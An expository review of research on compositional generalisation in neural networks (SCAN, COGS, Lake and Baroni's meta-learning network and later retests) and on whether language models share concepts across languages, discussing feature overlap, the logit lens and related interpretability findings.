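Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a popular test of recombination, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network learns to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, training includes the word "jump" only by itself, and the network must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". People find this kind of recombination easy, and can use a new adjective such as "daxy" in any number of sentences as soon as they learn it. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks of the time scored almost perfectly on a random selection of commands but did very badly with words they had met only in isolation and with commands that required longer sequences of actions.

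*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) used sentences closer to ordinary English. Networks learned to translate them into logical formulas from about 24,000 examples that deliberately left out some combinations. For instance, a noun might appear only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). The networks got 96–99% of familiar kinds of sentence right, but only 16–35% of the new combinations.

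Later models learned to put a familiar word into a familiar structure where they had never seen it, as with the hedgehog, but they still failed when the structure itself was new. Their training included sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "the cake on the plate" is the object, but none like "The cake on the table burned", where such a phrase is the subject. T5, a pretrained model, got 97% of the cases with familiar words in new positions right, but none of the cases with this new structure. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) dismisses success on the first kind of case as "smart template filling", since the model only needs to put a word into a pattern it has already learned.

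Part of the failure came from the benchmark. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) noticed in *ReCOGS* that COGS numbers the things in a sentence by word position, so the cat is x_1 in "A cat rolled Lina" and x_3 in "Lina rolled a cat". A model had to reproduce these numbers exactly, although they contribute nothing to the meaning. More deeply nested sentences are longer, so they needed numbers the model had never written. Deleting the "x" and the underscore raised one network's score on a new-word test from 62% to 81%, and other changes that preserved meaning let even basic networks make progress on new structures. Their corrected test was still very hard for the models of 2023.

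The choice of notation can also inflate a model's score. Models scored well on a simplified version of COGS without variables, but that version represented "A zebra needs to walk" as if a zebra needed some zebra, not necessarily itself, to walk. The formula did not record that the same animal fills both roles, so models could get full marks without solving that part of the binding problem.

### A network that practises learning words

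In ordinary training, "jump" always means the same thing, so a network can do well by memorising how people use it. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, prevented this by training a small transformer on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own random rules. For each language, the network received a handful of worked examples and a new expression to interpret, all as one string. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network could succeed only by working them out from the examples. Lake and Baroni call the method meta-learning for compositionality because the network learns how to learn.

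The languages consist of invented words that stand for sequences of coloured circles. A shortened item looks like this:

- dax → red
- wif → green
- lug → blue
- dax fep → red red red
- wif blicket dax → green red green
- dax kiki lug → blue red
- wif blicket dax kiki lug → ?

In the examples, "fep" means that the colour before it appears three times. "Blicket" puts the colour on its right between two copies of the colour on its left. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on its left with whatever is on its right. Solving the last line requires first working out "wif blicket dax", which gives green red green, and then swapping it with the blue of "lug" to get blue green red green. The full task also had a fourth colour word that appeared in the examples only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN.

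Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the questions correctly. The network answered 82.4% correctly when it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, and 100% when it always chose the most probable answer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. This likeness is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-style mistakes into the training data at about the rate people made them. They also trained an "algebraic" version on correct answers only.

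The method nearly eliminated errors on the older tests with new words. The error rate fell from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" test, and from 6.08% to 0.87% on the new-word cases in COGS. But the network still got everything wrong on longer SCAN sequences and new COGS structures. Lake and Baroni attributed these failures to productivity rather than systematicity and claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

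### The 2026 retest

Goodale and Mascarenhas ran further tests on the algebraic version, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the worked examples from the original test and randomly generated 100 new expressions from the same words. They ran each expression with every possible pairing of words and colours, since it should make no difference whether "dax" means red or blue. The network was right under every pairing for 51 expressions, under only some pairings for 24, and under none for 25.

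They examined one failure closely. With English names for the three rules ("thrice" for fep, "surround" for blicket and "after" for kiki), the network could handle expressions like "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which Lake and Baroni had tested. It often failed when only the first colour changed, as in "red surround blue after blue thrice". The correct answer is blue blue blue red blue red, and the network gave the corresponding answer in 46% of the pairings. Another 24% of its answers fit a different grouping of the words, one the designers had not intended but a lenient marker might accept. The other 30% fit no possible grouping. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne".

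Accuracy on this expression also depended on the held-out colour, whose word appeared only by itself in the worked examples. At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas repeated the test with the examples in random order, in case the original order was unlucky.

| Held-out colour | Correct, original order | Correct, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
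| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |

Shuffling the examples helped with every colour, but yellow remained by far the hardest. No rule of the language mentions yellow, so a system that applied the same rules to every colour should handle yellow as well as the others. The effect of the examples' order also suggests that the network was relying on something besides the rules.

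Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested rules outside the range used in training, where every rule had produced between two and eight circles. When they replaced "thrice" with a rule that repeats a colour nine times, the network could not learn it. It also could not learn a rule that leaves the colour as it is, so the failures cannot be explained by answers being too long. Between two and eight, accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose, matching the falling frequency of longer rules in training. If the examples included a rule outside the range, the network could not even copy an answer already given in its input.

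They also trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One that never saw a rule with four circles could not reliably repeat a colour four times, though it had practised with three and five. Another saw all lengths from two to eight equally often and struggled to generalise at all. Someone who understands repetition and has practised with three and five should also be able to manage four. These results suggest that the networks had learned skills tied to particular lengths.

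Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found a weakness in how the network had been validated. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 languages for this, none of them identical to a training language. But 179 of the 200 used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, and differed only in which word had which meaning. The network could score highly on these languages by memorizing the combination and using the examples to match the words to it.

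Woydt and colleagues ran each question ten times and found languages on which the network was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst, it kept confusing a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". They regard this as a systematic error because the network seems to have a wrong belief and apply it consistently. They are more troubled by a case where it grouped the words of an expression one way for most colours and another way for a particular colour combination. The model they tested appears to be the one also trained on human-style mistakes, so some errors were to be expected, but not a 59% error rate.

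### Do people do any better?

Lake and Baroni can reasonably reply that the people in their study got almost a fifth of the answers wrong, often in patterned ways, so humans aren't perfectly consistent either. Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on thought experiments about what people can do. Lake and Baroni think the matter should be settled by giving people and networks the same questions, and on the questions they used, the network did as well as people. They had also conceded in 2023 that the network would not automatically cope with kinds of generalisation it had not practised. Its failure to repeat a colour nine times is an example.

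They can also argue that people need practice. Children become better at learning words as they grow up, and mastering algebra or programming takes years of schooling. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, suggest that large language models get similar practice from ordinary text, so that learning to predict the next word is partly learning to learn. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* provides separate evidence that supports the general idea. In that study, a network trained on many tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples, and like people it did better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed up.

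Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that there are two kinds of human error. A person who once had a bad experience with someone called Bill may stumble over a sentence about him, but this does not mean that their knowledge of English is incomplete. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a faculty can do, from performance, what people do with it on a given occasion. Yet the network that failed was the algebraic one, which had no human-style mistakes in its training and was the best candidate for a model of competence.

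Neither side has tested people on the 100 new expressions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and anyone who can repeat a colour three times and five times can almost certainly repeat it four times. It is less obvious that people would do better on the longer expressions. Lake and Baroni have shown that an ordinary transformer can learn to recombine parts over a limited range without anyone building symbols into it. Unless people turn out to fail in the same ways, this does not show that the transformer has human-like systematicity.

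### Current models, and proofs that a computer can check

Lake and Baroni's network has about 1.4 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while large language models have billions, so its failures are weak evidence about what larger models can do. When Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on their task, it got 58% right.

A later attempt to show that language models lack compositional structure is already out of date. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The model accepted "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" as grammatical, where "glart" is both an alien creature and a verb meaning to please, although the extra word at the end makes the sentence ungrammatical. Murphy and colleagues concluded that deep learning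 is "hitting a wall with respect to compositionality". But they used only 26 prompts, each run three times. Many prompts also required explicit judgments about odd sentences, which fluent speakers can find difficult even when nothing is wrong with how they think.

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, test something closer to everyday use. They turned 756 situations from law, medicine, finance and robotics into 54,756 questions, so that each situation comes in many wordings. One concerns a customer who wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed. The correct legal category is "courts", so a model should answer yes to "Is this a courts question?" and no to "This is not a courts question, correct?" In the printed example, the model says yes to both. The nine open models tested, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, had high average accuracy but almost never got every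 wording of a situation right.

The second measure is very strict because most situations have at least 54 yes-or-no versions. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of situations (0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.06). A score near zero therefore shows that models are not perfectly consistent, but is not enough by itself to show that they use the wrong kind of representation. The confusion over "not" is more informative, since one mark of a language of thought is a component for negation that works the same way on every subject. Framing QA also leaves out the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

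Those models write long proofs of mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, and a computer program checks every step. This is impressive evidence of recombination, because the model cannot have looked up the answers, and a proof that passes must match many roles to their fillers consistently. The checker rejects a proof if, for example, a variable stands for one thing on line 40 and another on line 400. The 25 failures with coloured circles therefore don't show that neural networks are unable to produce long, correctly structured arguments.

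But because the checker rejects faulty drafts, a correct proof doesn't show how many steps the model got wrong before reaching it. Nor does it show whether the model failed on problems of the same form with different objects, which is the kind of gap the systematicity argument is about.

A lookup table can also get every sentence of a small language right, but Russin and colleagues describe a test, proposed by the philosopher Gareth Evans, that can detect one. The tester adds a new name to a language with ten names and ten predicates, and teaches the speaker one sentence containing it. A speaker who combines words will also understand the name with the other nine predicates, but one who has learned each sentence separately will have to learn those nine sentences too.

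SCAN's test with "jump" follows the same plan, and new proofs go far beyond it. Tests like these can make it very implausible that a system relies on a stored list. They don't show whether the system is instead a classical machine, a network that adds up vectors as Smolensky proposed, or a large set of partial methods that make up for one another's gaps. They also don't provide the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

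### The same question in two languages

People who speak two languages can usually learn a fact in one and report it in the other. *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) tested whether models can do the same, using multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic exams and cultural quizzes. Four models answered each question in its original language and in an English version from Google Translate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the original language first and English second.

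| Model | Chinese questions | Korean questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 60.5 / 54.5 | 63.6 / 60.3 | 61.6 / 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.5 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7 / 52.8 | 69.6 / 62.1 | 79.9 / 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7 / 61.2 | 78.1 / 67.6 | 83.8 / 77.5 |

Models did better in the original language in ten of the twelve comparisons, even though they are trained on far more English than Chinese, Korean or Arabic. Kang and Kim conclude that a model's internal thinking is tied to the language of the question. They then added instructions such as "Think in Chinese and answer in English" to the English questions, which raised accuracy in all twelve cases, by between 0.1 and 3.2 points. Telling models to think in English about questions in the original languages lowered accuracy in all twelve, by between 0.2 and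 2.8 points.

The effect was always in the same direction, but the instructions recovered only a small part of the gap, and they may not have changed the language of thinking. "Think in Chinese" also hints that the question is about China. Kang and Kim could have checked whether this hint mattered by adding an English sentence saying that the question is about China. Gemini's gain of 3.2 points, the largest, could also have come from what it wrote before answering. It mostly wrote out its reasoning in Chinese, so only 28% of its replies in that condition were in English.

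The gap could arise even if models don't think in Korean or Chinese. Machine translation can spoil a question, especially one about local customs or names with no standard English form. A model may also have read about a Korean festival only in Korean, under its Korean name. A bilingual person who had done the same might know all about the festival and still not recognise it from an English description, and we wouldn't infer that they lack language-neutral concepts. The experiment counts against the prediction that a model can reach everything it knows from any language, but it doesn't distinguish between a model that thinks in separate languages and one whose shared concepts are easier to reach from some words than from others.

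A better test would be to train a model on invented facts in one language and question it about them in another, because researchers would know exactly which of these facts it had been trained on and in which language. Kang and Kim took a step in this direction by training Llama on 100,000 statements about Korean culture. After training on the Korean statements alone, it correctly answered 62.9% of the English versions of the Korean questions, compared with 64.5% when "Let's think in Korean" was placed before each statement. However, the statements were not about the facts in the questions, so the experiment does not trace any particular fact from one language to the other.

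### Toast in Chinese and English

Reasoning tests avoid some of these problems, because the question can contain all the information a model needs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Under the Shadow of Babel*, 2025) wrote 400 short causal chains in matching Chinese and English. In one, a toaster heats, the bread toasts and the aroma spreads, and the model has to name the final result of the toaster heating. They also wrote each chain backwards, so that this one starts with the aroma and ends with the toaster.

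A small model, Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters, got 91.0% correct in English and 91.2% in Chinese when the cause came first. When the effect came first, it got 88.5% correct in English but only 76.5% in Chinese. Wang and colleagues point out that Chinese writers usually put the cause first, while English writers often begin with the effect. They think the model had learned from Chinese text to treat whatever comes first as the cause. A thinker that represents causes and effects independently of word order should find the two versions equally easy once it has understood the sentence.

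The results for larger models, reported in an appendix, suggest that this is a limitation of small models rather than a lasting effect of Chinese on reasoning. On the reversed chains, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 scored 95.5% in both languages, and the 14-billion version scored 97.5% in both. The 32-billion version scored 3.5 points higher in Chinese. Size is not the only factor, since Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.8% in English but 81.5% in Chinese. It was also weaker in Chinese with the normal order. A model's training data in each language probably matters as much as its size.

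Equal scores do not prove that a model's thinking is neutral between languages either. A model could score 95.5% in both English and Chinese by using one shared way of representing causes, by using a separate skill for each language, or by translating Chinese into English and reasoning in English. Researchers would have to examine its internal states to find out which.

### Reasoning aloud in Hebrew

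Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, call the language of this written reasoning the model's "language of thought". That language is closer to inner speech than to Fodor's Mentalese.

Xu and Zhang controlled which language the model reasoned in by starting its reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" into that language. When the reasoning ended, they added an English sentence that committed the model to answering in English. They asked each of 100 open-ended questions 15 times and counted how many of the 15 answers were really different. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, reasoning in English produced about 4.3 different answers per question. Reasoning in other languages produced 5.4 on average, and reasoning in Hebrew produced 6.2. When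 each of the 15 answers came from reasoning in a different language, there were 6.6.

Across four models, the share of distinct answers was between 5.3 and 7.7 percentage points higher in languages other than English. The gain was often smaller on a second set of questions, and only half a percentage point for one model. Another AI model graded the non-English answers one or two points lower out of 100. Mixing languages also gave a wider spread of answers to survey questions about cultural values, but this variety does not show which moral judgments a model would make in a given language.

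The experiment shows that the language of the written reasoning affects the answer. The model could still use language-neutral concepts internally, because each word a transformer produces depends on the words it has already written, and Hebrew words have different associations from English ones. Unequal training could also produce the effect. Developers do much of their work on refining answers in English, which may lead a model to favour a few replies in English and give more varied ones in Hebrew.

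Xu and Zhang also found that the model's activations differ according to the language of its reasoning, and that its answers are more varied when it reasons in languages whose activations are further from those for English, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. But they averaged the activations over the written reasoning. A model writing in Hebrew has to keep track of the language, whatever the content, so its activations would differ somewhat from those for English even if the two languages shared every concept.

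## Measurements: how far features overlap between languages

Researchers test whether a model uses the same concepts in English and Chinese by giving it a text and its translation and counting the features that activate on both.

### Counting shared features

Feature overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. It ranges from 0, when the texts share no features, to 1, when their features are identical. Suppose an English paragraph activates 100 features, its French translation activates 110, and 70 of these are the same. Subtracting the 70 shared features so they aren't counted twice gives 100 + 110 − 70 = 140 features in total, so the overlap is 70/140, or 0.5.

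An overlap of 0.5 is higher than it sounds, since in this example 70% of the English features are also active in French. The measure also needs a baseline, because two unrelated texts can share features too, for example if both contain commas, use the past tense or come from a newspaper. If unrelated paragraphs had an overlap of 0.45, a score of 0.5 for translations would mean very little.

Lindsey and colleagues applied this measure to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took paragraphs on many subjects, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. They calculated the overlap for each layer and each pair of languages, then did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same languages as a baseline. In the first and last layers, most features were specific to one language. The overlap rose in the middle layers, as one would expect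 if a model turns words into concepts early on and concepts back into words at the end.

According to Anthropic, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The increase in overlap was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. English and French have many similarly spelled words, so even a model that relied mainly on spelling would show some overlap between them, but spelling cannot explain the result for Chinese.

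Two choices may have raised the measured overlap. Claude wrote the translations, and it may have followed the English more closely than a human translator would. The measurement also counted features that were active anywhere in a paragraph, which is a lenient test. A paragraph about volcanoes will activate volcano features somewhere in any language, even if the model represents the meaning of each sentence differently across languages.

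### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared whole activations rather than lists of features. They hypothesized that a model places inputs with similar meanings close together in one shared space, whether in English, Chinese, arithmetic or computer code. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central region of the brain combines information from "spokes" such as the visual and auditory areas.

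They tested this with 5,260 English sentences and professional Chinese translations. For each pair they calculated the cosine similarity of the two activations, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and subtracted the average similarity of mismatched sentences. Translations were more alike than mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mostly on English, of Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, and of BLOOM, whose training data had no dominant language. A shared space therefore does not require a dominant training language.

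Arithmetic gave a similar result. The activation for "5+3" was closer to the activation for "two plus six" than to those for English expressions with a different value, although "5+3" and "two plus six" share no numbers.

Models represent grammatical concepts, as well as word meanings, with features shared across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two models and found that a single feature often represents a grammatical concept in many languages. When they removed only the multilingual features, a classifier that had identified these concepts did little better than guessing, in every language. These features are still only a shared vocabulary, since a feature that marks a noun as plural does not represent who did what to whom.

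### Sharing in successive models

Evidence suggests that languages share more inside a model as models improve, even though a larger model has more room to store English and Swahili concepts separately. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, examined 20 open models in English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. They define a neuron as any row or column of a model's parameter matrices, and count it as belonging to a language if switching it off noticeably changes the model's output for text in that language. Usually fewer than 1% of neurons met this test. Chen and colleagues classed those that belonged to all six languages as shared and called the others that met the test "exclusive".

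Within a series of models of similar size, newer versions had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons. This ratio rose with the models' scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and school mathematics, with an average correlation of 0.92. Some of the groups were very small, such as three generations of Qwen with 7 billion parameters. With only three points, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation that high about one time in eight. The same trend generally held across different families of models, which strengthens the evidence.

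The definition of "exclusive" makes the trend harder to interpret. A neuron that matters in five of the languages but not in Swahili counts as exclusive. If a later model learns better Swahili and uses that neuron for it, the neuron becomes shared, even though the model handles the other five languages the same way as before.

Chen and colleagues also switched off each kind of neuron and measured the damage with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In older models such as LLaMA-1 and the Qwen1.5 series, shared neurons mattered about as much as exclusive ones, and they call the sharing superficial. In the Qwen2.5 series, switching off the shared neurons did far more damage in every language, often by several orders of magnitude. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

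They interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought. The result shows that newer models have a small set of neurons that all six languages depend on, but those neurons need not represent concepts. If some of them merely keep activations at a size that later layers can handle, switching them off would also ruin predictions in every language.

More capable models may share more features between languages because sharing lets a model use what it learns in one language in all the others. A model that connects English and Swahili texts about malaria to the same concepts can predict the Swahili ones better, even though it has seen far fewer of them. The comparison of Haiku with a smaller model fits this explanation. However, Chen and colleagues tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, and neither study includes a model released after early 2025.

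### Do models think in English?

About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English, and only 0.13% was Chinese. The model might handle Chinese by translating it into English, working out the answer in English, and translating that answer back. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this inside the model. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur". Llama-2 correctly answered 花 ("flower").

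To see what happened before the model reached this answer, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. It takes the vector from an earlier layer and applies the matrix that normally produces the model's final scores. This shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

In the first half of the layers, the lens produced nothing meaningful. It then gave the English word "flower", and gave 花 only near the end. In the largest Llama-2 model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to 70. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when Llama-3 processed Chinese Wikipedia articles. In Baichuan-2, English text instead passed through a stage in which Chinese dominated. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, and the lens mostly gave symbols with no obvious meaning.

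Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the strongest case that models think in English. When Llama-3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French nouns. It did not show English equivalents for small grammatical words such as "du". Schut and colleagues had four models write 720 sentences each and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in this way. For Mandarin, the figure was 71% in Gemma-2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama-3.1 and 41% in Aya-23, which had trained on the most languages. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret because in a language like Dutch, some words, such as "water", are spelled the same as in English, so the lens cannot show which language they belong to.

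Schut and colleagues also steered the models by adding a vector to their activations to push them towards a topic such as animals. Vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Wu and colleagues used the words for "good" and "bad" to change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text, and found that English vectors worked about as well as Spanish and Chinese ones. Either result is hard to explain if the models stored concepts completely separately for each language. English vectors may have worked better in the first study because the models were trained on far more English and so extract a topic more accurately from an English sentence. Their advantage therefore doesn't show that the models think in English.

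### How the logit lens can mislead

The lens can show an English word even if nothing in the activation is English. Suppose that an activation has three numbers. The first records how strongly the concept of a flower is present. The second is for the language, with positive values for English and negative ones for Chinese. The third holds something that later layers need, such as the fact that the task is translation. Let the output vectors for the two words be

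flower = (0.9, 0.4, 0)

花 = (0.6, −0.8, 0)

and let the activation in a middle layer be (1, 0, 5). The score for each word is the dot product of its vector with the activation, which is 0.9 for "flower" and 0.6 for 花. The lens therefore shows "flower", although the number for language is zero. English wins because its word has a stronger connection to the concept.

If a later layer changes the second number to −1, the score for "flower" falls to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the score for 花 rises to 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the model now writes Chinese. The concept stayed the same throughout, and the model did not translate anything from English. The lens also cannot detect the 5, because neither word's vector uses the third number.

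Wendler and colleagues prefer an explanation of this kind for their results. They measured how closely activations lined up with the directions that words use, on a scale where a typical word would score 100%. Llama-2's activations stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so the lens could not show most of their content. They conclude that the model's internal common language consists of concepts, and that these concepts are closer to English than to other languages.

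Lindsey and colleagues traced connections between Claude's features and concluded that the features are multilingual but English is the default output language. The multilingual features had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages. To produce those words, the model relied more on additional features, such as one for saying "large" in French.

Other methods of identifying an activation's language give different results from the logit lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same activations, in studies covering up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, corrects each layer's vector before reading it, using a correction learned by predicting the final layer. The third groups activations by language and checks which group a new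 activation most resembles. The ordinary lens leaned much more towards English, while the other two usually favoured the languages in the task.

This doesn't prove that the ordinary lens is wrong, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output and could hide an English stage that exists. All three methods also have to divide their results among a list of candidate languages. They can divide them evenly, but they cannot show that an activation belongs to no language. Bayazit and colleagues therefore advise against using any of them alone to identify a model's inner language.

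An experiment that changes the output is more informative. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) gave Gemma-3 pairs of translation prompts and copied the activation at the last position of one prompt into the other, one layer at a time. When the copied activation came from a prompt that asked for English, the model began to answer in English from about layer 16 of 34, whether or not the two prompts contained the same sentence. The content of a sentence first carried over at layer 17, and the choice between languages other than English was not settled until about layer 24.

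A general default to English appeared one layer before the sentence's content, and two other models showed the same order. If the model first translated each sentence into English, one would expect the English signal to appear together with the content. The experiment changed only the last position in the prompt, so the model may already have represented the content at earlier positions. Even so, the result fits the intermediate view of Wendler, Lindsey and their colleagues better than the view that models translate everything into English. Models that learned mostly from English do seem to have concepts that lie closest to English words, but there is much less evidence that they reason in English sentences.

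### One language in two alphabets

Comparing English with Chinese changes the script, vocabulary and grammar at once. Serbian allows a more careful test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other without changing the words. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and had native speakers check the paraphrases. The table shows the average overlap across all layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model.

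| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | Script | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

Karne counted only the features active at the end of each sentence, typically 10 to 20. If two sentences each activate 15 features, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about eight, and an overlap of 0.13 means they share three or four. In the best layer, the overlap between English and the Russian paraphrase reached 0.57, or about 11 features out of 15. Even rewording a sentence in English lowers the overlap to 0.63, so perfect overlap isn't a realistic target for translations.

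Karne then tested the labels that researchers use to interpret features. Another language model usually writes these labels. If a label such as "Olympic athletes" is accurate, the feature should respond to Olympic athletes in any language. Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described what the sentences said. The next table shows how often these features failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence.

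| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the figure for English. Part of this gap arises because Karne chose features that were known to work in English and Russian. That choice cannot explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, because neither was used to select the features. For example, the feature labeled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

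The most likely explanation is the amount of training text. Over 40% of web pages are in English, 6–7% are in Russian and less than 0.3% are in Serbian, and most Serbian online is in the Latin alphabet. Karne acknowledges that the model may still represent the meaning when a feature is missing, because a more general feature for sport might be active instead. But anyone who relies on a feature's label to find a concept would miss it much more often in Serbian than in English, and couldn't tell this from the label.

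Overlap also depends on the subject. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, studied English, Hebrew and Russian words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" and "sick". For each language they listed the 100 features that most favoured the slang meaning. Only nine features appeared on all three lists in one layer, and ten in another. Both counts are well above the average of 0.74 when they shuffled the labels at random, but over 200 features in each layer appeared on only one list. In the layer with nine shared features, the English and Hebrew lists had 15 of their 185 distinct features in common, an overlap of about 0.08. Kialy and colleagues suggest that the small shared core may be centred on English.

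### *The Little Prince* in three languages

People who speak different languages may also represent meanings in similar ways. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used brain scans of 112 people (49 English speakers, 35 Chinese speakers and 28 French speakers) who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Each recording lasted about an hour and a half.

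The study used three small language models, each trained on only one of the three languages. For each listener, Zada and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from the activations of the model for that listener's language. They fitted it on eight of the story's nine parts and tested it on the ninth. A formula fitted to an English speaker also predicted brain activity in French and Chinese speakers who heard the same passage in their own languages. Predictions succeeded in nearly the same places across languages as within a language, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two brain maps. Predictions across languages were slightly weaker overall, particularly in areas that process the sounds of speech.

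The figure of 0.974 describes where in the brain the predictions worked, not how accurate they were. Zada and colleagues acknowledge that the test was relatively easy, because the story is a children's book and its professional translators tried to preserve the meaning. In another test with 58 languages, a listener's brain activity was easier to predict from languages related to their own. Like those in language models, the shared representations are therefore only partly neutral between languages.

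The brain scans are compatible with Fodor's view that all humans have the same inner language because it is innate. But the three language models also came to resemble one another, although they had no innate concepts and were not trained on each other's languages. After Zada and colleagues rotated one model's activations to line up with another's, matching sentences had somewhat similar activations, especially in the later middle layers. The correlation was only about 0.15 higher than for untrained models. The models presumably became similar because English, French and Chinese texts describe the same world, and people could come to share concepts for the same reason.

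### Idle features and missing order

Two texts can activate the same features without those features affecting what the model does. The older models in the study by Chen and colleagues had many shared neurons, but these mattered no more than the others. Qian and Scherrer found a clearer example when they used sparse autoencoders to look for the signals that control the output language. Some features clearly distinguished between closely related languages, yet changing the last position, where these features were active, did not change the output language. The default to English, by contrast, strongly affected the output, but no set of features could reproduce it. A list of active features can therefore include some that do nothing at that point and omit signals that matter. To find out whether a shared feature serves the same function in two languages, researchers have to take its value from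 one and put it into the other.

A set of features also has no order. Suppose a model had only three features, for John, Mary and loving. "John loves Mary" and its French translation, "John aime Mary", would both activate all three, so their overlap would be 3/3, or 1. But "Mary aime John" would activate the same three, so its overlap with "John loves Mary" would also be 1. The model would get a perfect score for neutrality between languages without being able to represent who loves whom.

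Features tied to roles would give a different result. If the first sentence activated {John-subject, loves, Mary-object} and the reversed one activated {Mary-subject, loves, John-object}, they would share one of five distinct features, an overlap of 0.2. The studies of Claude and of Serbian compared translations with unrelated texts, not with reversed sentences, so their results cannot show whether the features are tied to roles.

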